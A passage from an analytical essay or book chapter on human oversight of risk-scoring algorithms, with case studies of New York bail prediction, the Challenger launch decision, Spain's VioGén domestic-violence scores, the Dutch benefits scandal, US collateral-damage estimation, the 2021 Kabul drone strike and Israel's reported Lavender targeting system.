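Unaided human judgment has most of the same gaps. A judge never finds out what the people she jailed would have done if released, and her sense of who is dangerous also comes from past cases. An incomplete calculation may therefore be better than none.

The best evidence for this comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the study cited earlier for its finding that New York judges released many high-risk defendants. According to the 2017 working paper, the researchers had data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on part of the data, using facts available to the judge, and tested it on other cases. "Crime" in the New York results mostly means failing to appear in court, because state law required judges to consider only that risk when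 setting bail.

The algorithm gave the riskiest 1 percent of defendants a 62.6 percent chance of missing court. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court. This suggests that the judges did not know of anything that made these particular people much safer than the algorithm predicted.

To find out whether an algorithm would have chosen better, the researchers had to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. Their first comparison avoided this problem. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers knew how the people released by the most lenient judges had behaved, so they could calculate what would have happened if a court had jailed more of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They compared this with what the stricter judges had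 achieved by jailing more people.

| | Increase in jailing | Fall in crime |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, for the same fall in crime | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

The stricter judges often jailed lower-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

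The researchers then simulated replacing all the judges' decisions with the algorithm's ranking. This meant releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. They assumed that a jailed person would have behaved like released people with similar records. This assumption would fail in the example of the 40 defendants who made threats in court, because the threats were not in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested how much such hidden differences could matter and found broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions. The simulation produced the reductions mentioned earlier, of up to 24.7 percent in crime with no increase in jailing, or up to 41.9 percent in jailing with no increase in crime.

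The gains extended beyond missed court dates. Violent crime also fell, and the ranking could reduce racial disparities at the same time. The researchers found a similar pattern among 151,461 people charged with serious crimes in 40 large counties across the country, where most judges also had to consider the risk of new crimes.

These results come from simulations of a court that follows the algorithm. In Dane County and Virginia, where real judges could ignore a score, safety did not detectably improve. The algorithm also drew on hundreds of thousands of similar cases, so we can infer little from its success about the rare or unprecedented events that worried Keynes. For routine bail decisions, though, its success is strong evidence that the gaps in a calculation are not enough reason to prefer a judge.

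### What an overseer can add

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether the judges' extra information helped. They trained a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded facts. If judges departed from these predictions because they had noticed something important, their real decisions should have been better than the predicted ones. The predicted decisions were much better. Whatever else influenced the judges in individual cases, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

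Like the judges who relied on out-of-state addresses, an overseer can't justify an override just by pointing to something outside the data. An overseer probably has good enough reason to depart from the score if a man waits outside the victim's workplace, but probably not only because he looks untrustworthy.

Most overseers get less help in finding such facts than the Colorado teams did. An officer sees the same "medium" rating and the same two buttons whether or not the man has been waiting outside the victim's workplace, because the computer cannot detect a fact that nobody entered. If she looks further only when the output seems odd, she will miss the cases where she could contribute most. She needs a list of what the form leaves out and time to ask the victim about it.

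Even then, she can't detect every gap from one file. Someone has to compare predictions with outcomes over several months to see the effect of text-message reminders, and compare districts to see different arrest rates. Even a complete set of outcomes doesn't show what people in jail would have done if released. These errors, like the breakdown of the heart-sound AI, are easier to find for someone who can see many cases at once.

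## Why do people keep following a risk procedure where it no longer applies?

An organisation that sees many cases at once is well placed to notice when its risk procedure has stopped working. Organisations often receive such warnings and carry on. Part of the explanation is normalisation, the process by which people come to treat a provisional or doubtful practice as routine and safe. With a risk score, it can happen in these steps:

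1. An agency adopts the score as an aid for staff, who still make the decision.
2. The agency ties resources, such as patrols, to each level of the score.
3. Staff must justify a departure from the score, but they can follow it without giving a reason.
4. Later officials, such as judges, find the score in the file and cite it as a finding about the case.
5. When a score turns out to be badly wrong, people blame the information that went into it, and the procedure stays.

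The agency can end up using a number to settle questions its designers never tested it on, even if nobody in this sequence is lazy or dishonest.

Objections to a tool are easier to raise before an agency invests in it, because changing course afterwards is hard. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics to judge 13 uses of AI. All four groups that rated tools for predicting reoffending called them unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself rather than to how well the tools worked. The researchers recommend holding such discussions early for this reason.

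### The shuttle Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold had stiffened the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concluded from the records that NASA managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the launch schedule. Engineers had designed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings that sealed them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated, calculated that a ring could survive more erosion than this, and officially accepted the risk. When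 later flights brought more damage, they again analysed it, accepted the risk and launched. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", because engineers had come to expect damage that the design was supposed to rule out.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected that a much warmer flight had also suffered damage. The engineers had seen worse soot after the cold flight, but they couldn't prove that cold was the cause, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. In Vaughan's account, the engineers were at a disadvantage because an impression without measurements counted for little under NASA's standards for technical argument.

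On the evening before the launch, the participants compared only the flights with ring damage, although better evidence was available. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights, and found damage on all four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer flights. The participants also had no flights from the conditions they were about to face. NASA had come to accept ring damage at 53°F and above, and it relied on that experience on a morning when the air at the launch pad was 36°F (2°C).

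Much of this could happen with a risk score. An officer's unease about one case may not count for much when the score has seemed to work for a long time. NASA's engineers could at least see the scorched rings, but an officer may never learn how her cases turned out, so a police force can get used to errors without noticing them.

The failures also look different. The loss of Challenger stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years, whereas killings after a low risk score happen one at a time. Even a calibrated score misses some dangerous cases, so an agency can always describe the latest killing as part of the expected error.

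Vaughan's study covers one organisation and starts from a disaster. Engineers often analyse an unexpected flaw, accept it and turn out to be right, and those decisions rarely lead to an investigation. So a history of accepted warnings is a good reason to recheck a procedure's assumptions, but it doesn't prove the procedure is unsafe.

### Risk management on paper

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had built elaborate systems of limits, approvals and reports that were meant to cover every risk to the firm. In *The Risk Management of Nothing*, Michael Power (2009), an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argues that these systems followed the "logic of the audit trail". Managers concentrated on what they could document and control within their own bank, and neglected how banks depended on one another. The systems gave them security only under certain conditions,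 and at worst an illusion of security, which is the "nothing" of the title.

If the argument applies to risk scores, an agency will have most confidence in the steps that leave a record. A supervisor can check that an officer answered every question, accepted the risk level and made the required calls. But the file may look the same whether the victim spoke freely or was too frightened to say much.

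Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that individual officials also have a personal motive to follow the computer. An official who contradicts it has to write a detailed justification and takes the blame if the decision goes wrong, whereas an error made by following it counts as a fault in the protocol. The argument is legal and sociological, and the paper presents no new data on how officials behave.

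Power's essay also presents an argument rather than measurements, and the comparison with banks is limited because bankers, unlike police officers, could profit from ignoring a danger. Records can also expose a failing procedure. If Spanish police had not recorded risk levels, nobody could have counted how many of the women who were later killed had been rated low risk.

### How VioGén works

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén, its system for cases of violence by a partner or former partner, in July 2007. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules, police had used it for more than 831,500 women and over seven million assessments by January 2025.

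When a woman reports a man, an officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions. The questions include whether he used a weapon, whether the violence has escalated in the past six months, and whether she has told him that she wants to leave. The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the points. Unlike the invented police form described earlier, the Spanish form lets officers answer "not known", but the order tells them to do so as little as possible.

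*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for the version that police used until 2019. The maximum score was 77 points.

| Level | Points on the first assessment | Share of active cases in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.4 | 43.5% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 46.0% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 10.1% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.45% |
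| Extreme | above 45.3 | 0.04% |

At the lower levels, a woman mainly gets follow-up calls. Higher levels bring patrols past her home, access to a shelter and monitoring of the man's movements. At "extreme", the police guard her around the clock. They must reassess her within 72 hours at "extreme", seven days at "high" and 30 days at "medium".

The designers chose the cut-offs so that few women at the lowest level would suffer another attack, most of the serious cases would rank above "medium", and the number of women at each level would match the resources available to protect them. A level therefore depends partly on how much danger a woman is in and partly on how much protection the police can provide, but an officer or judge who reads "low" takes it only as a measure of danger.

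### From the police station to the court

According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), the 2004 law behind VioGén required teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, who would go beyond a questionnaire and also assess the man directly. The government set up several teams, but spending cuts after the 2008 crisis sharply reduced the effort. Meanwhile, the police, sceptical of VioGén at first, came to organise their work around it, according to a 2024 New York Times investigation republished by The Star.

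Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it. This suits a force that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm, as the calculations for the invented police force showed. But an officer may raise the level only if she sees signs of danger that the questions don't cover. She then has to arrange the protection that the higher level requires, or report that her unit can't provide it. Accepting the computer's level takes no extra work, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

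Officials told the Times that police accept the score about 95 percent of the time. Eticas traces the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, so it predates the 2019 and 2025 revisions. Since officers can't lower a score, the figure means they raised about 1 in 20. Like the agreement rate in Dane County, the rate doesn't show how much the score influenced officers.

Judges receive the score too. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as "negligible". The next day, with a swollen black eye, she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, he stabbed her to death. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and to protect her.

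In another case, a judge relied partly on a score that measured a different risk from the one the court had to consider. In February 2018, a woman in Castellón whom AlgorithmWatch calls Itziar P. reported her husband's threats to the police. She had recorded him saying, "I will take away from you what you love most". The police's VioGén assessment rated the risk "low". She asked a judge to forbid him to see their two young daughters, and the judge refused, partly because of that assessment. Seven months later, he killed both girls. VioGén estimated the risk of another attack on the woman and did not flag children at risk until 2019. Even an accurate estimate of her risk would have been a poor guide to whether the girls were safe with their father.

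Martinez, Garcia and colleagues similarly conclude that a VioGén score can be a good argument for more police protection but not for jailing the accused man before trial. A judge should want stronger evidence for detention, because detaining someone needlessly takes away his liberty, while a needless patrol wastes police time.

Some judges use the score more carefully. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, described VioGén as one element among several. She sometimes grants restraining orders to women rated at "negligible" or "low" risk, and sometimes finds no danger to women rated "medium" or "high". The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the scores influence police and courts. It is therefore unclear how common refusals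 like the one near Seville are.

### When the answers get the blame

The 2025 order states that VioGén's accuracy depends closely on the quality of its data, and it calls careful police work the key element. Individual cases often support this. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of wood. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. Her neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but the police interviewed neither, according to the investigation in The Star. VioGén rated her risk as "low". Her brother-in-law later asked her lawyer for help and heard that the police would do nothing because of the low score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating.

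Eticas interviewed 31 women who had gone through an assessment. More than 80 percent described problems with the questionnaire, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock, and 35 percent never learned their risk level. The women all came from one network of survivors, so problems may be less common among victims in general.

Even if bad answers explain each failure, they can still be a reason to doubt the procedure. VioGén works best when a victim can give complete information to an experienced officer who has time to investigate. If many victims are frightened and many officers are rushed, the police are routinely using the score outside those conditions. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, complained to the Times that people credit the system for its successes but blame its failures on human error.

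The ministry has blamed the answers, but it has also changed the formula. In 2019 it added a separate calculation for the risk of a killing, along with warnings about children at risk. According to Juan José López Ossorio, the ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, the number of women rated "high" then almost doubled. NASA's managers had also responded to warnings with analysis, but they kept accepting the same kind of damage.

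### What the figures can show

The Times examined judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 that gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them "negligible" or "low". That is more than half, but fewer than we would expect if the score were unrelated to the danger of a killing. Women at those two levels made up 87 to 94 percent of active cases between 2015 and 2021, so with an unrelated score, about 85 to 92 of the 98 would have had those ratings.

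So VioGén seems to have picked out some of the women in greatest danger, even though the police gave those women more protection. The comparison is rough because the police reassess active cases and levels may fall over time, while the 98 ratings may come from soon after an attack. A smaller count is less favourable. According to a leaked document that AlgorithmWatch describes, 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting the man had a low or unspecified risk, about as many as chance alone would produce.

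The ministry objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. These objections are reasonable, because the designers tested the version used until 2019 by following 3,907 women for only five to seven months, and each VioGén case concerns one woman and one man. A killing several years later, or by someone else, doesn't show that the original score was wrong.

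But the police keep reassessing active cases, so a killing long after the first assessment may come soon after a later one. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 55 cases the objections apply to. The ministry counted 247 women killed since 2007 after an assessment, but declined to release their risk levels.

Those 247 women are about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 victims in the system by 2024. The ministry cites this figure to show how rare killings are, and rare events are very hard to predict. But the figure is not evidence that the scores are accurate, because the percentage could be similar even if the system rated every woman "low".

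Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advised on VioGén from the start, thinks it should be judged on repeat assaults, which are much more common. In a 2017 study by López Ossorio's team, it ranked women who were attacked again as higher risk than women who were not in about 66 to 80 percent of comparisons. The equivalent figure for the American pretrial tools is 64 to 73 percent. By this standard, VioGén is a fairly good tool of its kind, although its developers did most of the research on it.

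Its labels are still easy to misread. About 8 percent of women rated "negligible" risk and 14 percent of those rated "low" risk have reported further harm. In the invented police example, 14 percent was the rate for the "medium" band.

The ministry's most impressive figure is the fall in repeat attacks since 2007, from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent. If VioGén contributed even a modest part of that fall, it has spared many women another attack. But there is no comparison group, and other things also changed; more women may have started to report less dangerous men, for example. Suppose that 100 women report violence and 40 suffer another attack. If another 167 women then report men who never attack again, the rate falls to 15 percent although nobody is safer. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole fall, but we can't rule it out from the percentages alone.

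They also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the patrols and calls, which the police could have assigned without a computer. Researchers cited by Eticas consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. Withholding protection from some victims would be unacceptable, but a trial could withhold just the score, as the child-protection trial in Colorado did. Social workers there still decided whom to investigate. Spain could test VioGén similarly by letting officers assign protection without a risk level, though it would have to suspend the link between levels and measures for those cases.

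### The overhaul and its critics

In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul, which officials described as long planned (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new software, VioGén 2, had been in use since October 2024 (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025), and the new rules took effect in mid-2025. Officers now have to enter more information. An official said that new questions and better calibration had reduced the risk of error (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025).

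The overhaul also abolished the "negligible" level. According to the order, the name didn't fit cases in which serious attacks followed. Judges can therefore no longer cite a "negligible" risk as a reason to refuse a restraining order. But "low" can also mislead, because the order defines it as roughly the risk an average female victim faces, and victims are in more danger than women in general.

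Each risk level still has compulsory measures, and officers can still raise the level but not lower it. The report still goes to the judge and the prosecutor. It lists every answer, including each "not known", so a judge who reads beyond the risk level can see how much the police failed to find out.

Criticism continued in 2026. Prosecutors counted 50 women murdered in 2025 and pointed to failures in protective measures and forensic assessments (Chiappe, 2026, *Spanish prosecutors report negligible false allegations and rising repeat offenders*). In October, Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén because only 1 percent of active cases were at high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). In November, the ministry counted 1,046 cases at those levels out of 106,992 active cases (Europa Press, 2026, *Interior sitúa en 106.992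 los casos activos por violencia de género*).

The share of women in the top two levels, 1 percent, isn't obviously too low. It was 0.85 percent in 2021 and only 0.2 percent in 2015. The 247 killings up to 2024 amount to about 15 a year, so these levels have more than enough room for every woman who would otherwise be killed. It is harder to know whether the right women are in them. But if the aim is to prevent every repeat attack, intensive protection for 1 percent will reach only a small part of the women who need it.

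The shortage of specialists also persisted. In *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, Bolaños (2026) reports that in October 2026 Spain's chief prosecutor for violence against women called VioGén 2 a "good" tool, but that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist.

At the beginning of December, Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry was preparing another protocol. It will include new risk factors drawn from dozens of murders and attempted murders, and the next government will have to introduce it. To identify useful factors, analysts will also need to look at similar cases without a murder or attempted murder. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake made the evening before the Challenger launch, when the participants looked only at flights with damage.

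### Flags without reasons

Spanish officers at least know the answers behind a score, because they entered them. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a computer model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring ones. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. Foreign nationality was one of the factors that raised the score.

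A Spanish officer who doubts a score can recheck questionable answers, but a Dutch official who found nothing wrong couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or they had missed the problem. It was therefore natural to keep looking. Even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its benefit for the whole year, and some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

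The model was only part of the cause. The authority also ran group investigations that treated many parents as suspects because of the childcare agency they used, and it interpreted the law as requiring full repayment after minor errors. The country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019. So a parent who appealed could face an official who didn't know why they had been flagged, and then judges who upheld the penalty.

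## What does human approval add when a military system scores targets and estimates deaths?

Before an air strike, American planners estimate how many civilians it will kill or injure, and the estimate helps determine who may approve the strike. Those who approve it can check the calculation or its assumptions, such as the assumption that the target is an enemy.

### How planners estimate civilian casualties

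The American method appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the country's most senior officers. It centres on five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
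4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The analyst works through up to five levels of analysis, by hand or with software. At each level, the analyst looks up the distance within which the weapon is dangerous and measures it out from the target. If nothing civilian lies inside that area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which usually has a smaller danger area and tighter restrictions on the attack. At level 4, for example, the bomb generally has to explode underground or inside the target.

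A rating of "low" still allows some risk of serious harm. At the first three levels, the danger area ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If ten people stand just outside it, each with an independent 9 percent chance, the probability that at least one is seriously wounded is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. The distances in the tables are rounded up as a precaution, but the 10 percent limit is still a choice about how much risk to accept.

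Only level 5 produces a number of casualties. For each building or open area within range, the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The analyst takes the number of people from a regional table, which has separate figures for day and night, unless better local information is available. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For a building, it is 1 if any part of the building is within the inner half of the danger area and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

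In an invented example, the target stands between a block of flats and a workshop.

| | Flats | Workshop | Total, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected area (square feet) | 3,000 | 2,000 | |
| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 1 | |
| People per 1,000 square feet, day | 2 | 3 | |
| People per 1,000 square feet, night | 4 | 0.5 | |
| **Estimated casualties, day** | 1.5 | 6 | **8** |
| **Estimated casualties, night** | 3 | 1 | **4** |

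If one corner of the flats were slightly closer to the target, their casualty factor would be 1 and the night estimate would rise from 4 to 13, even though the real danger would hardly change.

### How a threshold turns an estimate into a permission

Under the 2015 instruction, the rules for each operation could include a cut-off for civilian casualties. Suppose the cut-off in the example is 5. The night estimate of 4 is below it, so the analyst rates the target "5 Low" with the restriction "night attack only", and the estimate does not trigger a requirement for special approval. If the table had listed six people per 1,000 square feet of the flats at night instead of four, the night estimate would have been 6. The target would then be "5 High", and the Secretary of Defense or the President would have to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that power.

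A number in a population table can therefore determine whether an officer in the field or the President makes the decision. The fifth question still applies below the cut-off, because four casualties may be excessive for a minor target. But an officer under pressure can easily read "low" as the answer to that question too, much as the judge near Seville treated a "negligible" risk score as a reason to refuse a restraining order.

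The 2015 film *Eye in the Sky* dramatises this pressure. A British colonel wants to destroy a house in Nairobi where suicide bombers are preparing an attack, but a nine-year-old girl is selling bread nearby. The officer who calculates the risk gives the girl a 45 to 65 percent chance of dying. The colonel needs a figure below 50 to get approval, so she suggests other points of impact and tells him to make it work, until he offers 45 percent, "possibly". She passes that figure on, the strike goes ahead, and the girl dies.

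The scene is fiction, and the real American method estimates the number of casualties rather than one child's chance of survival. *Drone-Cinema, Data Practices, and the Narrative of IHL* (Krebs, 2022) uses the scene to examine what military lawyers take for granted, since many of them praised the film as realistic. Krebs argues that the original range was already speculative, as was the assumption that the people in the house were terrorists, though viewers naturally blame the colonel for corrupting an objective figure. The argument over percentages also distracts from other options, such as having the Kenyan team that stood ready arrest the suspects.

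Krebs is right that the first figure was not a plain fact, but it was less bad than the second. If analysts estimate before they know which answer their commander wants, someone can later compare a few hundred of their estimates with what happened and correct the method. Once analysts start aiming for 49 percent, the records mix honest estimates with adjusted ones and become much less useful for correcting the method.

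The 50 percent line, which decides whether the strike gets approval, also makes little sense on the film's own terms. The officers expect the bombers to kill 80 people. Anyone willing to accept a 45 percent chance of killing the girl to prevent those deaths should hardly change their mind at 55 percent.

The Pentagon removed the casualty cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that this took away a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated with data on weapons and strikes. A cut-off forces senior people to look at the worst cases, but it may also make everything below it seem approved in advance, so removing it could have made commanders more or less careful.

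### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge the limits of their method. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions, for instance when a bomb sets off stored ammunition, because nobody can predict them consistently. It also leaves out people whose presence planners cannot foresee, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. Flat, open ground can make a weapon dangerous at a greater distance than the tables list. Planners do not have to make an estimate for many directly aimed weapons, including tank guns and most aircraft cannon.

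The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the values as "ground truth" and tell analysts never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. Analysts must also tell the commander their assumptions and uncertainties, which few of the risk procedures described so far require. When time is short, a pilot or an observer on the ground can make a quick "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode with more risk.

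According to a footnote to the first of the five questions, operational experience indicates that most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentified targets. The calculation cannot catch these errors, because identification comes before it. The analyst has to confirm that someone has identified the target, but does not identify it. If a family's house is misidentified as an enemy headquarters, the analyst may carefully estimate the danger to the neighbours and leave out the family.

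Researchers have also questioned how well the military tests its estimates. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*, a study for the Joint Staff recommended in 2010 that the estimates be checked against real outcomes, and a follow-up co-written by Larry Lewis repeated the recommendation in 2018. Such checks require an accurate count of the dead. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, bases its official figures for 2025 on incidents in which officials found civilian casualties "more likely than not". If ten strikes each had a 40 percent chance of having harmed civilians, about four of them probably did, but this standard would count none.

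### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People, not an algorithm, selected the target, watched it for eight hours and approved the strike, so the case tests the human judgment that is supposed to make automated targeting safe.

Three days earlier, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. General Frank McKenzie described the 36 hours before the strike in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). Commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some contradictory, about imminent threats. One recurring report was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones watched a compound linked to ISIS-K, and a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 in the morning.

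The team followed the car as its driver picked up passengers, stopped at offices, and loaded and unloaded bags and jugs. At 4:51 p.m. he backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The team chose to strike then because the car was stationary, and the missile hit at 4:53. The team had set it to explode inside the car to limit the danger to others.

| What the team believed | What investigators concluded |
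|---|---|
| The first compound had links to ISIS-K | Correct; rockets came from it the next day |
| The driver was working for ISIS-K | He was an aid worker, Zemerai Ahmadi |
| The men had loaded explosives | The car was probably no threat |
| Two adult men were at the scene | Ten civilians died, including seven children |
| A second explosion suggested a bomb | A propane tank behind the car had most likely ignited |

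The team chose a stationary target and set the fuse carefully, but these precautions depended on having identified the car correctly and on the belief that no civilians were near it. They could not protect children whom nobody had noticed. One stop on the route was a compound that housed an office of the aid group Nutrition and Education International. McKenzie's words, "which we now know", imply that the team did not know this at the time. Someone who had looked up the address or knew the neighbourhood might have told them what the video could not show.

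Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a second investigation from outside the chain of command. His team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found no violation of the law of war and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but he concluded that nobody saw the child at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

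Confirmation bias means reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Some invented numbers show how it can turn eight hours of watching into false confidence. Suppose that after the car's visit to the compound, there is a 20 percent chance that the driver is a bomber, or odds of 1 to 4. The team then sees five more events, such as the loading of a bag. An aid worker also loads bags, so each event is only 1.2 times as likely if the man is a bomber. The odds rise to:

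0.25 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.62

That is a probability of about 38 percent. If the team treats each event as twice as likely for a bomber, it gets odds of 0.25 × 2⁵ = 8, or a probability of about 89 percent. More hours and more drones would increase this error, because each new event adds to it. They would help only if they revealed something that a bomber and an aid worker do differently.

According to CBS News, Said recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation. Such a team could have asked at each stop what an innocent driver would be doing there. But if it had only the same video and intelligence reports, it could have raised doubts but not settled them.

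Time pressure was part of the problem, although the official accounts of it are hard to reconcile. McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but he also said that the team lacked the time to study the pattern of life around the target. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said told reporters he had spent weeks reviewing what the team had to absorb in hours. The team formed a theory about the car over eight hours but apparently did not have enough time to test it.

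Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from this one, which he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and says the strike raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The footnote on misidentified targets supports that view, because although the evacuation was exceptional, misidentification was the most common type of error that the Joint Chiefs knew of.

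Military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died, according to the New York Times account quoted in Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*. The account draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation, which the Times obtained after a lawsuit, as JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes. McKenzie said that his command acknowledged the possibility of civilian casualties about six hours after the strike. Leaders still kept defending the strike for more than two weeks.

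### Lavender and the 20-second approval

Dozens of people spent a day on one car in Kabul, whereas Israeli officers have described a process in Gaza in which a computer supplied the names and each approval took seconds. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said that a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, a number that depended on where the army set the threshold.

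According to the officers, the army had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. It then allowed staff to treat the list almost as an order. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

At that speed, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 errors. Approval adds little if the reviewer checks only the person's sex, because that check catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. If women made up one in twenty of the errors, the check would remove 185 and leave 3,515. These are names on a list, not deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on it.

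The officers also criticised the estimates of civilian deaths. For many strikes on homes, they said, software reduced the pre-war number of residents by the share of people thought to have left the area. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten registered residents counted as having five, though it might have been empty or full of displaced relatives. For junior suspects, the army reportedly accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike. It also skipped the usual post-strike check of who had died, so it lacked the information needed to correct the estimates.

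The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial and the testimony are partly compatible, because a tired officer could carry out the required examination in 20 seconds. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would do much to settle the dispute.

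Later reporting supports the testimony about casualty thresholds. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said it had followed the law. The reporting does not confirm the 20-second figure or the 10 percent error rate, which rest on the testimony.

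An Israeli intelligence officer also described a case in which human review helped. The officer told the Associated Press in 2025 that a translation program had confused the Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for "payment". The person checking the translation missed the error at first, and people who had only talked about payments could have ended up on target lists. The officer, who was there only by chance, noticed it. Reviewers who don't read Arabic may never see a mistake like this, which an Arabic reader can catch in seconds.

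### Human judgment under time pressure

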